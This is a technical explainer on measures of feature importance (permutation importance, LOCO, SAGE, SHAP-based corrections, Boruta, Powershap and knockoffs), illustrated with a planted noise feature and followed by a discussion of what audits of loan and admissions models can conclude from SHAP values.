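In random forests, out-of-bag rows can replace held-out data. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, found three definitions of permutation importance in the main software packages. Some measure each tree's error and others the whole forest's, on either out-of-bag rows or a separate test set. People use these versions interchangeably, but with dependent features they converge to different quantities as the sample grows. One package also divides the score by its standard deviation. Bénard and colleagues call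 this questionable because the score's standard deviation is close to zero for a useless feature, so dividing by it can produce a high score.

### Leaving a feature out and refitting

LOCO, short for "leave out covariates", trains a second model without the feature and compares the two errors:

LOCOⱼ = E[(Y − f̂₋ⱼ(X))²] − E[(Y − f̂(X))²]

Here f̂₋ⱼ is the refitted model. LOCO measures how much worse the training procedure does when run without the column. In the example, refitting without z gives 0.5x, because x and z were uncorrelated in the training rows. The expected squared error on held-out rows is 1 without z and 1.01 with it, so LOCO is −0.01. On training rows, including z lowered the error by 0.01, so LOCO is +0.01.

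Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define LOCO for the target function instead of a fitted model. Let f*₋ⱼ be the best predictor without feature j. Then

E[(f*(X) − f*₋ⱼ(X))²] = E[(Y − f*₋ⱼ(X))²] − E[(Y − f*(X))²]

The left side is the average squared gap between the two best predictors, and the right side is the rise in error. They are equal because what remains of Y after the best prediction is uncorrelated with every function of the features. Fitted models don't have this property, so the two sides can differ. For z in world A, the squared gap is the mean of (0.1z)², or +0.01, on both training and held-out rows, but the difference in held-out error is −0.01.

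Verdinelli and Wasserman first estimate importance by the squared gap between the two models' predictions. This estimate can never be negative, and it doesn't use the outcomes once the models are fitted. Like SHAP, it therefore can't show whether a feature made predictions more accurate. However, the credit it wrongly gives a noise feature is the square of the coefficient's error, which shrinks quickly with more data. Only the difference in held-out error can show that a feature makes predictions worse.

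### SAGE

SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, divides a model's accuracy among its features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee proposed it in 2020. The players are the features, as in SHAP, but the earnings of a group S are the reduction in error from knowing those features:

v(S) = E[(Y − f̂_∅)²] − E[(Y − f̂_S(X_S))²]

f̂_S(x_S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known, which is SHAP's own value function, and f̂_∅ is the average output with nothing known.

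On held-out rows in world A, the expected squared errors are:

- with neither feature known, 1.25;
- with only x known, 1.00;
- with only z known, 1.26;
- with both known, 1.01.

Adding z before or after x raises the error by 0.01, so its SAGE value is −0.01. The SAGE value of x is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.24, the model's total reduction in error from 1.25 to 1.01. On the training rows, adding z in either order lowers the error by 0.01, so its SAGE value is +0.01.

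### SHAP applied to the error

SAGE gives one number per feature for a whole dataset. To see on which cases a feature helps or hurts prediction, we can compute SHAP values for the model's squared error on each case instead of its prediction. Lundberg and colleagues did this when monitoring their hospital model.

When x = 2 and z = −1, the model predicts 0.9 and z's ordinary SHAP value is −0.1. If the outcome is 1.3, z's marginal SHAP value for the squared error is +0.16, so z made the prediction worse. If the outcome is 0, that value is −0.10, because z lowered the prediction and moved it closer to the outcome.

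When marginal SHAP is applied to the squared error, the contributions of the noise feature z average zero on held-out rows and −0.02 on training rows, an apparent reduction in error of 0.02. Both averages match permutation importance. They differ from SAGE because SAGE averages the predictions over the possible values of z before computing the squared error, which removes the noise that z adds. Marginal SHAP computes a squared error for each possible value of z and then averages the errors, so they still include that noise.

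### A measure of the data alone

Williamson and Feng (2020) leave the fitted model out of the definition entirely. In their measure, a group of features earns the reduction in error that the best possible predictor could achieve with those features:

v(S) = E[(Y − E[Y])²] − E[(Y − E[Y | X_S])²]

A feature's importance is its Shapley value in this game. Verdinelli and Wasserman show that this value is a weighted average of LOCO values, one for each subset of the other features. The noise feature z has an importance of exactly 0 in world A and 0.01 in world B because the worlds have different target functions.

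Nobody can observe the best predictors, so Williamson and Feng estimate them by training a model on each of many sampled subsets of the features. They also derive confidence intervals. Unlike Gnasso's, which concern the output of f̂, these intervals concern the data, so a valid interval for z in world A should usually include zero.

### One noise feature under each measure

The signs of SHAP values for the error are reversed here so that a positive number means a reduction in error, as it does for the other measures.

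| Measure of z | World A, training rows | World A, held-out rows | World B, held-out rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Permutation importance | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| SHAP of the error, averaged | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| SAGE | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| LOCO | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Williamson and Feng | not a property of rows | 0 | 0.01 |

The first and last columns are the same for every measure computed on rows. On the training rows of world A, the accidental pattern looks exactly like a real effect of 0.1, so a measure that uses outcomes can show whether a feature helps prediction only if the model was not fitted to those outcomes.

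Permutation importance on held-out rows shows that z is useless but not that it makes predictions worse. The term 0.1z adds 0.01 to the expected squared error. Shuffling z replaces each irrelevant value with another of the same typical size, so the term stays in the model and inflates the error equally before and after. LOCO removes the term by refitting and SAGE removes it by averaging, so both compare the inflated error with the error without the term.

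The difference also affects features with a weak real effect. Suppose the true coefficient of z is β and the model has learned b. If z is independent of the other features, the expected values on held-out rows are

permutation importance = 2bβ

SAGE = LOCO = 2bβ − b²

With β = 0.04 and b = 0.1, permutation importance is +0.008, while SAGE and LOCO are −0.002. The feature has a real relationship with the outcome, but the model overestimates it so much that predictions would be better without the feature. Permutation importance would suit a scientist looking for relationships, while SAGE or LOCO would suit a developer deciding whether to drop the column.

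When the model is exactly right, b equals β and permutation importance is 2β², twice the LOCO value. Bénard and colleagues cite a general form of this result for independent features. Scores from the two measures are therefore on different scales, even for a perfect model.

### Models fitted to pure noise

SHAP and permutation importance differ most clearly when a model is trained on an outcome unrelated to every feature. Molnar and colleagues simulated this case using xgboost and 20 features. SHAP attributed importance to several of the features, but shuffling them in test data showed no importance for any. In a textbook chapter, Molnar expects a feature that the model uses but that is irrelevant to the outcome to have a permutation importance of around zero and a visible effect in SHAP importance.

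An earlier edition of the chapter, *Feature Importance*, has a similar example with a support vector machine, trained on 200 rows to predict random numbers from 50 random features. Its mean absolute error was 0.29 on the training rows and 0.82 on test rows. The outcomes came from a standard normal distribution, so always predicting zero would have given an error of about 0.80. The model had reproduced much of the training data but learned nothing that helped it predict new data. Shuffling a feature in the training rows raises the error because it disrupts some of that close fit, which doesn't exist in the test rows. SLDS LMU's *PFI*, a chapter on the choice between training and test data, makes the same point with a feature that is independent of the target. Shuffling such a feature shouldn't change the error on average, because the error before shuffling is already based on random values.

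In the regression with one real feature, 50 noise features and 1,000 training rows, the noise features had 72% of the total mean absolute SHAP. On 1,000 held-out rows, each noise feature's permutation importance would typically be within about 0.002 of zero, compared with 0.5 for the real feature. Permutation importance has a greater advantage over mean absolute SHAP when effects are weak. A feature with a true coefficient of 0.05 would have a permutation importance of about 0.005. On average, about one of the 50 noise features would rank above it by chance, compared with about six under mean absolute SHAP. Part of the improvement comes from having outcomes for 1,000 more rows.

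The choice between the two measures matters less for a model that doesn't overfit. Molnar notes that when a model generalises well, how much a feature changes the output correlates strongly with how important it is for accuracy.

### Correlated features

Permutation importance shuffles one column of a dataset, ignoring its relationship with the others, so it can create unrealistic combinations of values. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Permutation importance then depends on how the model extrapolates to such cases, as marginal SHAP does.

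The table uses the copies and the suppressor from the previous section to show how large the distortion can be. In the copy example, x′ is an exact copy of x and the outcome is 0.5x + ε. In the suppressor example, the outcome is s, and x₂ = d cancels the disturbance in x₁ = s + d. SAGE fills in unknown features by the marginal method, as is common in practice.

| Feature and model | Permutation importance | LOCO | SAGE, marginal | Williamson and Feng |
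|---|---|---|---|---|
| x′ in 0.25x + 0.25x′ | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| x′ in 2x − 1.5x′ | 4.5 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.125 |
| x₂ in x₁ − x₂ | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first two models make identical predictions on every real row. Yet shuffling x′ in the second raises the expected squared error by 4.5, more than three times the variance of the outcome, because the shuffled rows contain mismatched Celsius and Fahrenheit readings. Marginal SAGE is also misleading. It scores one column as harmful when that column doesn't worsen predictions, and it gives a score of zero to a suppressor whose removal would raise the error by 0.5.

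LOCO doesn't create impossible rows, but it gives zero to each of two identical columns. Williamson and Feng's Shapley-based measure gives both columns the same positive score, which they count as an advantage. Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that this solves the problem. If one predictive feature with a coefficient of 0.5 had 49 exact copies, LOCO would give all 50 columns zero, and the Shapley-based measure would give each 0.005, a fiftieth of the true contribution. A reader could overlook the feature in either ranking. Verdinelli and Wasserman also question why a feature's importance should depend on how it performs in hundreds of poor submodels that nobody would use.

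Bénard and colleagues base the choice of measure on the purpose of the analysis. A LOCO-type measure suits someone who wants the fewest features that still predict well, since one of two strongly correlated features should then be discarded. They favour Shapley-type measures for listing every influential feature for experts to study. Both correlated features should stay on that list because they may record different physical quantities.

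Several remedies restrict the shuffling. Molnar shuffles penguins' body mass within each species, so that a heavy Gentoo's mass doesn't end up on a lightweight Adelie. Body mass then matters greatly for predicting the sex of Gentoos and much less for Chinstraps. Borgonovo and colleagues propose a more general procedure that converts each feature to a normal distribution, predicts it from the other features, shuffles only the part that the prediction misses, and converts the result back. The new values stay within the range of the data, and the rows keep their original distribution if the dependence between the features is a Gaussian copula.

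Restricted shuffling measures only the information that a feature doesn't share with the others, so, like LOCO, it gives duplicates scores near zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman adjust LOCO for correlation by dividing it by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In a linear model this recovers the squared coefficient, but for an exact copy it divides zero by zero. They recommend this version but concede that no measure is perfect, since stronger corrections introduce other biases. For known duplicates, a practical alternative is to leave out the whole group and refit the model, which gives the correct value of 0.25 in the temperature example.

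Importance scores also depend on the model. Documentation from mlr-org, which maintains machine-learning software in R, describes a simulation in which x₂ has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.89 with a feature that does. According to the documentation, permutation importance and marginal SAGE should give x₂ falsely high scores, and the conditional versions should give it nearly zero. The high scores appear only if the model uses both features, as a random forest tends to do. If a linear model had learned a coefficient of zero for x₂, both marginal measures would give x₂ a score of zero. The near-zero expectation is right for conditional permutation importance on held-out rows, but not for conditional SAGE. The correlated feature can largely be inferred from x₂, so knowing x₂ alone reduces the error, and conditional SAGE gives x₂ a clearly positive value even if the model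 doesn't use it. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for diagnosing biased scores from methods that evaluate a model on newly created data points.

None of this affects the score of a true noise feature, which is independent of the others. But it can inflate the scores of correlated features, which can distort the ranking around the noise feature and make it harder to judge what counts as a large score.

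Some measures with similar names also don't use the outcome. One is the total index, which is half the average squared change in a model's output when one feature takes a new random value. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that permutation importance equals twice this index if the model is a perfect predictor. The example model isn't perfect in world A, where z has a total index of 0.01 but a held-out permutation importance of 0.

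### Cost and sampling error

Permutation importance needs only new predictions from an existing model. LOCO needs a refit for every feature, which means 79 refits for the mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues. The Shapley-based population measure needs far more, possibly thousands, because the number of sampled feature subsets has to grow in proportion to the number of rows (Williamson and Feng, as reported by Verdinelli and Wasserman). For random forests, Bénard and colleagues developed the Sobol-MDA, which estimates how much accuracy a forest would lose if it were retrained without a feature, and takes much less computation than retraining.

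Refitting also adds randomness from training. If two runs of a neural network on the same data differ in error by 0.02, a LOCO value of 0.01 from one pair of runs may be due to that randomness alone. Only an average over several runs would show whether the feature helps.

Every measure that uses outcomes also requires enough rows to detect the effect. For z in the example model, the difference in squared error between the models with and without z has a standard deviation of about 0.2 across rows. With 100 held-out rows, the standard error of LOCO is therefore 0.02, twice the size of the effect. It takes about 1,600 rows for the harm of 0.01 to be two standard errors from zero. Distinguishing world A from world B at two standard errors takes only 400 rows, because the expected values are 0.02 apart.

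Permutation importance also varies with the particular shuffle. Averaging over repeated shuffles reduces this variation but not the uncertainty from having few held-out rows. A dissertation by Freiesleben includes a formal method for quantifying the uncertainty of permutation importance when researchers use it to draw conclusions about the phenomenon rather than the model. Without an interval, a small positive score on a few hundred rows could mean that the feature helps slightly, does nothing or makes the predictions slightly worse.

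## Can SHAP values be corrected for learned noise?

Measures of predictive usefulness replace SHAP values with scores based on the model's error. Several researchers have instead tried to keep the SHAP values but remove the part due to learned noise.

### Weighting by the outcome

Loecher's 2020 paper proposes a simple correction that multiplies the feature's SHAP value by the outcome for each out-of-bag row, then averages the signed products.

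The idea comes from impurity importance. Li and colleagues showed that a feature's score in a tree is the outcome times the feature's contribution to the prediction, averaged over the tree's in-bag rows. Those contributions average zero, so the score is in effect their covariance with the outcome. Loecher replaces the contributions with SHAP values and the in-bag rows with out-of-bag rows.

In the example model, z's SHAP value is 0.1z. On held-out rows, the average of 0.1z × Y is 0 in world A, where z is noise, and 0.01 in world B. On world A's training rows, the average is also 0.01, so the method needs rows the model was not fitted to. On the Titanic data, weighting removed passengerID's credit on out-of-bag rows. In Loecher's simulations, it also separated the real feature from the noise features much better than ordinary SHAP did.

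If the features are independent and the model has no interactions, the weighted score is exactly half the held-out permutation importance, so it measures usefulness. It gives one number per feature for a whole dataset and can't explain a single prediction. For example, every weighted value is 0 for a passenger who died, because the outcome is 0.

When features are dependent, the score can fail to identify a useful feature. In the sensor example, the suppressor's SHAP values, −d, are independent of the outcome, s, so its weighted score is zero even though the suppressor improves prediction.

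### Shrinking by agreement between forests

Two forests trained on different rows should learn the same real patterns but different accidental ones. Loecher's 2023 paper uses this to correct individual SHAP values:

1. Split the data into two parts and fit a forest to each.
2. Compute SHAP values for the rows of the second part twice, once with the forest fitted to those rows (in-sample) and once with the other forest (out-of-sample).
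3. For each feature, fit a straight line that predicts the out-of-sample values from the in-sample ones.
4. Multiply the feature's in-sample values by the slope of that line.

A slope near 1 leaves the values almost unchanged, and a slope near 0 shrinks them almost to zero. A version that takes less computation fits only one forest and compares each row's SHAP values from the trees trained on that row with those from the trees that were not.

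Loecher compared in-sample and out-of-sample SHAP values on 240 simulated rows in which only a two-valued feature affected the outcome. The in-sample values explained 91% of the variation in the out-of-sample values for that feature (an R² of 0.91), and between 0.4% and 5% for the four noise features. If both sets of values were equally spread out, the slopes would be about 0.95 for the real feature and at most 0.22 for the noise features, so some false credit would remain after shrinking. In the Titanic forest, shrinking reduced the values for age as well as for passengerID.

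The method doesn't correct a linear model's SHAP values, although Loecher describes it as model-agnostic. Suppose the two fitted models have coefficients b₁ and b₂ for a noise feature z. Their SHAP values for z are b₁z and b₂z, which are perfectly correlated even if the coefficients arose by chance. The slope is b₂/b₁, so multiplying b₁z by it gives b₂z, the noise the other model learned. The method works on forests because each forest learns a different irregular pattern from a many-valued noise feature, and two such patterns are rarely correlated.

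### Allowing for small leaves

Zhu and colleagues ask how much an attribution could change if a tree had been trained on a few more rows. Their method keeps the splits fixed and changes only the leaf values. If 20 of the 60 training rows in a leaf belong to the class of interest, the leaf predicts 20/60. Adding one row with an unknown label gives a prediction range of 20/61 to 21/61.

A SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf values, so its lowest and highest possible values are easy to compute for a given placement of the extra rows. The "pessimistic" version adds the rows one at a time, each to the leaf where it widens the range most. The corrected score is the average, over the dataset, of the smallest magnitude in each range, which is zero if the range includes zero. Zhu and colleagues used two extra rows. In a forest, each tree gets its own extra rows, and the resulting range can be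 wider than necessary.

If a tree has a single split, on z, and the background data falls equally on both sides, the SHAP value of z for a row in the left leaf is half the difference between the two leaf values.

| Left leaf | Right leaf | Ordinary SHAP value | Smallest magnitude with two extra rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.083 |
| 400 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.20 | 0.198 |

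The correction therefore penalises attributions that depend on small leaves, where it is easiest to find splits that look useful by chance. It would penalise a real effect in small leaves just as much. The calculation uses only training outcomes, and Zhu and colleagues say it should not be treated as an out-of-sample test.

### Conflicting results

Both papers used the test with five real features and 45 noise features. The AUC in this test is the share of pairs that a score ranks correctly.

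| Score | AUC in Loecher (100 repetitions) | AUC in Zhu and colleagues (5 repetitions) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Out-of-bag SHAP | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Shrunken SHAP | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Pessimistic SHAP | not tested | 0.83 |

Shrinking was by far the best method in Loecher's experiment, but Zhu and colleagues found it slightly worse than no correction. The differences between methods in their results are small. With only five real features per repetition, the standard error of an average over five repetitions is roughly 0.05. The differences are more precise than that because the methods were scored on the same simulated data, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how much the differences vary. The pessimistic score's advantage of 0.01 over ordinary SHAP is therefore weak evidence that it helps.

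Loecher's gain of 0.23 is too large to be chance, so shrinking worked with those forests, whose leaves could contain a single row. If Zhu and colleagues used larger leaves, there was less learned noise for shrinking to remove, which would explain a smaller gain but not a loss. Larger leaves could also explain why ordinary SHAP did better in their test. They may be a better remedy than either correction, because they change the model as well as its SHAP values.

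### Comparing features with planted noise

Another approach adds columns that are known to be noise and checks whether each real column gets more credit than the noise columns. *Embedded all relevant feature selection with Random Ferns* (2016) describes Boruta, a widely used method of this kind. In each round, Boruta adds a newly shuffled copy of every feature, called a shadow, fits a model and computes importance scores. A feature gets a hit if its score is higher than the highest shadow score. Boruta accepts features that get hits in significantly more than half the rounds and rejects those that get hits in significantly fewer than half.

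The importance score can be mean absolute SHAP, as in the program BorutaShap. *The Evolutionary Path of Star-Forming Clumps in Hi-GAL* (2025) runs Boruta with both SHAP and a standard tree score. *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026) shuffles related features together in blocks, which preserves the correlations within each block.

*Powershap* (Verhaeghe, Van Der Donckt and colleagues, 2022) adds only one column of random numbers, which takes less computation. It fits the model at least ten times, each time with a new random column and a different 80% of the rows, and computes SHAP values on the other 20%. A feature's p-value is the fraction of fits in which its mean absolute SHAP is below the random column's average over all fits. By default, the p-value must be under 0.01, so with ten fits a feature can't fall below that average in any fit.

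Verhaeghe and colleagues acknowledge that this p-value is too small. Ten wins out of ten give a p-value of 0, while the correct formula gives 1/11, or about 0.09. They keep the smaller value because it allows a fixed cut-off and needs fewer fits.

The repeated fits also share most of their rows, so an accidental pattern in the data persists from one fit to the next, while the planted column is new each time. In the earlier regression with 1,000 rows and 50 noise features, about five or six of the noise features would beat the random column's average in all ten fits. Boruta is much stricter because it compares each feature with the best of 51 shadows. On average, fewer than one of the 50 noise features would beat the best shadow in most rounds. But a real feature with a coefficient of 0.05 would do so in only about one dataset in six, compared with nearly half under the ten-fit rule.

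In a forest, the number of distinct values also affects a feature's score. The best shadow will often be a copy of a many-valued feature, so a real two-valued feature may have to score higher than a shuffled passenger ID. The shapicant method avoids this by shuffling the outcomes, refitting the model, and comparing each feature's score with the score the same feature gets when there is nothing to learn.

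Shuffled copies are also a poor comparison for correlated features. If a useless feature is closely correlated with a useful one, a forest may split on it as a substitute, but its shuffled copy can't be one. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) points out that Boruta therefore doesn't control false positives when testing whether a feature adds anything to the others. Boruta accepted every variable in that paper's real dataset.

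### A decision with knockoffs

Knockoffs are artificial columns that keep the correlations among the original features. Barber and Candès introduced them in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014). A later version requires that swapping any feature with its knockoff not change the joint distribution of all the columns, and that the knockoffs add no information about the outcome once the original features are known.

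In *Knockoff Boosted Tree for Model-Free Variable Selection*, Jiang, Li and Motsinger-Reif (2020) fit boosted trees to the features and their knockoffs together, then subtract each knockoff's average absolute SHAP value from that of its original. If a feature adds no information about the outcome, this difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative differences estimates how many large positive ones are due to chance.

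Suppose a model has 12 features, and we want at most 20% of the selected ones to be false discoveries on average. The differences, from largest to smallest, are

0.40, 0.22, 0.15, 0.11, 0.08, 0.06, 0.02, 0.01, −0.01, −0.02, −0.03, −0.04

The rule is to find the smallest cut-off t for which

(1 + number of differences at or below −t) / (number of differences at or above t) ≤ 0.2

At t = 0.02, the ratio is (1 + 3)/7 = 0.57. At t = 0.04, it is (1 + 1)/6 = 0.33. At t = 0.06, it is 1/6 = 0.17, so we select the first six features.

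Suppose the difference of 0.02 comes from an ID column that scored 0.09 and whose knockoff scored 0.07. The difference of 0.06 comes from a two-valued feature that scored 0.07 and whose knockoff scored 0.01. The rule keeps the two-valued feature and drops the ID, although the ID has the higher SHAP score.

At 20%, the rule selects either no features or at least five, so it can't select any in the four-feature Titanic model. The guarantee also depends on generating valid knockoffs, which requires knowing or estimating the joint distribution of the features. Jiang and colleagues say that knockoffs that closely resemble the original features produce fewer false positives but make real effects harder to detect. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that their method of generating knockoffs is valid if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between the features.

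### Refitting on other seeds or samples

A simpler check is to refit the model several times and see whether the attributions change. Changing only the random seed shows how much the attributions depend on randomness in training. It does not reveal accidental patterns in the data, because every run uses the same rows. Least squares has no randomness in training, so it would give z the coefficient 0.1 every time.

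Bootstrap samples, which draw rows from the dataset with replacement, are more informative. In the example with 100 rows, z's coefficient would vary around 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, and it would be negative in roughly one sample in six. We therefore can't tell from the data whether z's effect is positive or negative. We also can't conclude that z is noise, because the same training data could have come from world B.

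The check has to keep the signs. If we compute mean absolute SHAP for each bootstrap model and average the results, z's score rises from 0.080 to about 0.093, because negative and positive coefficients both add to the score instead of offsetting each other.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that their ranges can replace repeated refitting. They compared the width of each range with how much the attribution varied over 100 bootstrap refits. The rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.92 for forests on four datasets, but only between 0.36 and 0.57 for single trees.

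### What a corrected value describes

Shrinking the attributions changes the explanation but not the model. If the correction worked perfectly for the example model at x = 2 and z = −1 in world A, the slopes would be 1 for x and 0 for z, and the attributions would no longer add up to the prediction. Loecher proposes restoring the sum by multiplying all the shrunken attributions by a common factor.

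| Attributions | x | z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Shrunken | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Shrunken and rescaled | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The model's prediction is 0.9. Rescaling matches it by taking 0.1 away from x, although x contributes exactly 1.0 in the model's formula.

Loecher states that the rescaled values also keep SHAP's other two properties, missingness and consistency. They do keep missingness, because an attribution of zero is still zero after multiplication. But they lose consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the feature contributes at least as much as before. Suppose the model's coefficient for z changes from 0.1 to 0.3 and the slopes stay the same. The contribution of x is unchanged, but the prediction falls to 0.7, and so does the rescaled attribution to x. Loecher also states that only Shapley values combine all three properties,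 which would mean that the rescaled values, being different, cannot.

Rescaling can even reverse the sign of an attribution. At x = 0.02 and z = −1, the ordinary attributions are 0.01 for x and −0.1 for z, and the prediction is −0.09. If z's attribution is set to zero, x's must be multiplied by −9 to match the prediction, so x gets −0.09 although it raised the prediction. At x = 0, no scaling factor can match the prediction, because all of it comes from z.

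Loecher's explanation for the passenger with ID 42 has the same problem in a milder form. After shrinking and rescaling, the ID makes only a very small contribution, and the attributions still add up to the forest's prediction. The corrected explanation looks more sensible as an account of who survived, but it is less faithful to the forest than the original explanation because the forest still splits on the ID.

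Adding noise features such as shadows or knockoffs requires training a new model on up to twice as many columns. The results can help decide which features to keep, but they don't describe the attributions of a model trained without the added columns. The ranges that Zhu and colleagues compute lose less information, since each contains the ordinary SHAP value and can be reported beside it.

If a correction shows that a feature's credit is probably noise, an analyst can remove the feature and refit the model. In the example, refitting gives the model 0.5x, whose ordinary SHAP values are 1.0 for x and 0 for z. These equal the shrunken values in the table, and they are faithful to the new model. The new model's expected squared error on new data is also 0.01 lower than the original's.

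## What can an audit conclude from SHAP values?

An auditor checks how a deployed model treats people. The model's decisions depend on everything it learned, including any noise, so a SHAP value for a noise feature is useful evidence of that treatment.

### A loan that depends on an application number

Suppose a lender scores loan applications with this fitted model:

score = 500 + 2 × income − 30 × missed payments + 0.002 × application number

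Income is in thousands of dollars. The lender gives each application a random number from 0 to 9,999. This number is therefore a noise feature, but the model has learned a small coefficient for it by chance. The lender approves scores of 605 or higher.

One applicant earns $80,000, has missed two payments and has application number 1,000. The applicant's score is 602, so the lender refuses the loan. The average score is 600. Because the model is linear, each marginal SHAP value is the feature's coefficient times the applicant's value minus the feature's average, that is, coefficient × (value − average). *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the same formula.

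| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80 | 60 | +40 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | −30 |
| Application number | 1,000 | 5,000 | −8 |

The application number has the smallest SHAP value of the three, but it was enough to change the decision. The same applicant would have scored at least 605 with any number from 2,500 up, so three quarters of the possible numbers would have led to approval.

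The lender should tell the applicant this. The missed payments also lowered the score, which would have been 632 with one fewer missed payment, but nobody should be refused a loan because of a random number. The developer should remove the number, refit the model and rescore earlier applications. Since the number is unrelated to the other features, their coefficients would barely change, and this applicant would score about 610. The SHAP values don't show that people with low application numbers are more likely to default, because the calculation used no repayment records. A test on held-out loans would show that the number doesn't help prediction.

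Even if Loecher's shrinking and rescaling worked perfectly, they would hide the number's role from the applicant, who would see +8 for income and −6 for missed payments.

The number moves a score by at most 10 points compared with an average number, so it can change the decision only for applicants within 10 points of the threshold. If 10% of applicants are in that range and evenly spread across it, the number changes the decision for a quarter of them, or 2.5% of all applicants. The number's mean absolute SHAP value is 5 points, but an audit can't infer this percentage from it because SHAP values for the score don't take the threshold into account.

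An auditor also needs to know how the lender assigns the numbers. Numbers issued in sequence carry information about the date of the application, and numbers issued in blocks to different branches carry information about the neighbourhood. Either could have a real relationship with default, in which case the number would not be a noise feature.

### What large and small values do not show

A large attribution doesn't justify using a feature. It measures the model's reliance on the feature, which the developer still has to justify. If the application number's coefficient were 0.01 instead of 0.002, its SHAP value for this applicant would be −40, and the model would be worse. Even a feature that improves predictions may be unacceptable in a lending decision, for instance because the law forbids its use.

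A small attribution doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. An applicant with application number 5,000 gets a SHAP value of 0 for it, because 5,000 is the average, although a different number might have changed the decision. Interactions can also produce a zero, as Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, show with an invented model for university admissions:

f(g, d) = g + d − 2dg

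Here g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, d is 1 for one department and −1 for the other, and the university admits applicants whose score is above zero. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 0, so the university rejects her. A man who applies to the same department scores 2 and gets in. If gender and department are independent and each has mean 0, the four values of the game for the woman are:

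- with neither feature known, 0;
- with only gender known, 1;
- with only department known, 1;
- with both known, 0.

Gender contributes 1 if it is added first and −1 if it is added second, so its SHAP value, the average of the two, is 0. The same is true of department. Both of her SHAP values are therefore 0, even though a man applying to the same department would have been admitted.

An auditor would find the problem by looking at other applicants. Gender has a SHAP value of 2 or −2 for everyone who applies to the other department, and if all four combinations are equally common, its mean absolute SHAP value is 1. But an auditor investigating one complaint may see only the zeros.

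Kumar and colleagues propose reporting a "Shapley residual" with each SHAP value. The residual measures how much a feature's contribution depends on which other features are already known. It is zero for a feature that always adds the same amount, but nonzero for gender in the admissions model, where its contribution switches between 1 and −1.

A similar cancellation occurred in a decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. For one reading, knowing the light level raised the predicted probability of occupancy from 0.24 to 0.40 when the hour was unknown, but lowered it from 0.25 to 0.01 when the hour was known. The SHAP value for light was the average of +0.16 and −0.24, only −0.04.

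Residuals don't detect learned noise. The loan model has no interactions, so all its residuals are zero, including the one for the application number. Computing residuals also requires the model's value for every subset of features, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues add that people may find residuals as hard to interpret as SHAP values.

### Proxies for a protected attribute

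A SHAP value of zero for sex doesn't show that a model treats men and women alike. Suppose a lender's model doesn't use sex but deducts 25 points for a gap in employment, which 60% of female applicants and 20% of male applicants have had. The deduction lowers women's average score by 10 points more than men's. Marginal SHAP gives sex a value of zero and attributes the whole effect to the employment gap.

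Conditional SHAP would attribute part of the deduction to sex, but it would not show whether the deduction was justified. That depends on whether people with employment gaps default more often and on what the law allows. An auditor has to compare approval rates and error rates between groups to find out how the model affects each group. Both comparisons require data on applicants' sex. Comparing error rates also requires repayment data, which lenders usually have only for the loans they approved.

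A large attribution to a protected attribute is also ambiguous. The attribute may be a suppressor variable, as in the hiring example from Haufe and colleagues, in which case removing it from the model's inputs could make the predictions depend on it more.

A truly random application number can't be a proxy for sex, because it is independent of every other feature. If a model uses the number, the effect on its predictions is equal for men and women on average but arbitrary for individuals, and comparing group averages would not reveal that arbitrariness.

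### Irrelevant to the decision, or unrelated to the outcome?

All these interpretations assume that SHAP describes the model correctly. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that even exact SHAP values can be misleading about which features matter for a prediction.

Huang and Marques-Silva compare SHAP values with a logical definition of feature relevance. A set of features is sufficient for an output if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the output, whatever values the others take. If no feature can be left out without losing this guarantee, the set is an "abductive explanation". A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation of the output, and irrelevant otherwise.

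Consider a classifier that outputs 1 if feature 1 is true and at least one of features 2 and 3 is true, and 0 otherwise. When only feature 3 is true, the output is guaranteed to be 0 because feature 1 is false, so features 2 and 3 are irrelevant. Yet *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives exact SHAP values of −0.417, −0.042 and 0.083 for features 1, 2 and 3, assuming that all combinations of inputs are equally likely.

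Irrelevant features can even outrank relevant ones. This can happen with just two features, as in a model with the following outputs:

| | Feature 2 = 0 | Feature 2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 = 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Feature 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both features are 1, so the output is 1. Feature 1 guarantees this output whatever the value of feature 2. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average output is 1.5. Fixing feature 1 changes the expected output from 1.5 to 1 if it is fixed first and from 0.5 to 1 if it is fixed second, and these two contributions cancel. Fixing feature 2 changes the expected output from 1.5 to 0.5 if it is fixed first and has no effect if it is fixed second. SHAP averages over the two orders, so it gives 0 to feature 1 and −0.5 to feature 2, even though feature 2 has no influence on the output once feature 1 is fixed.

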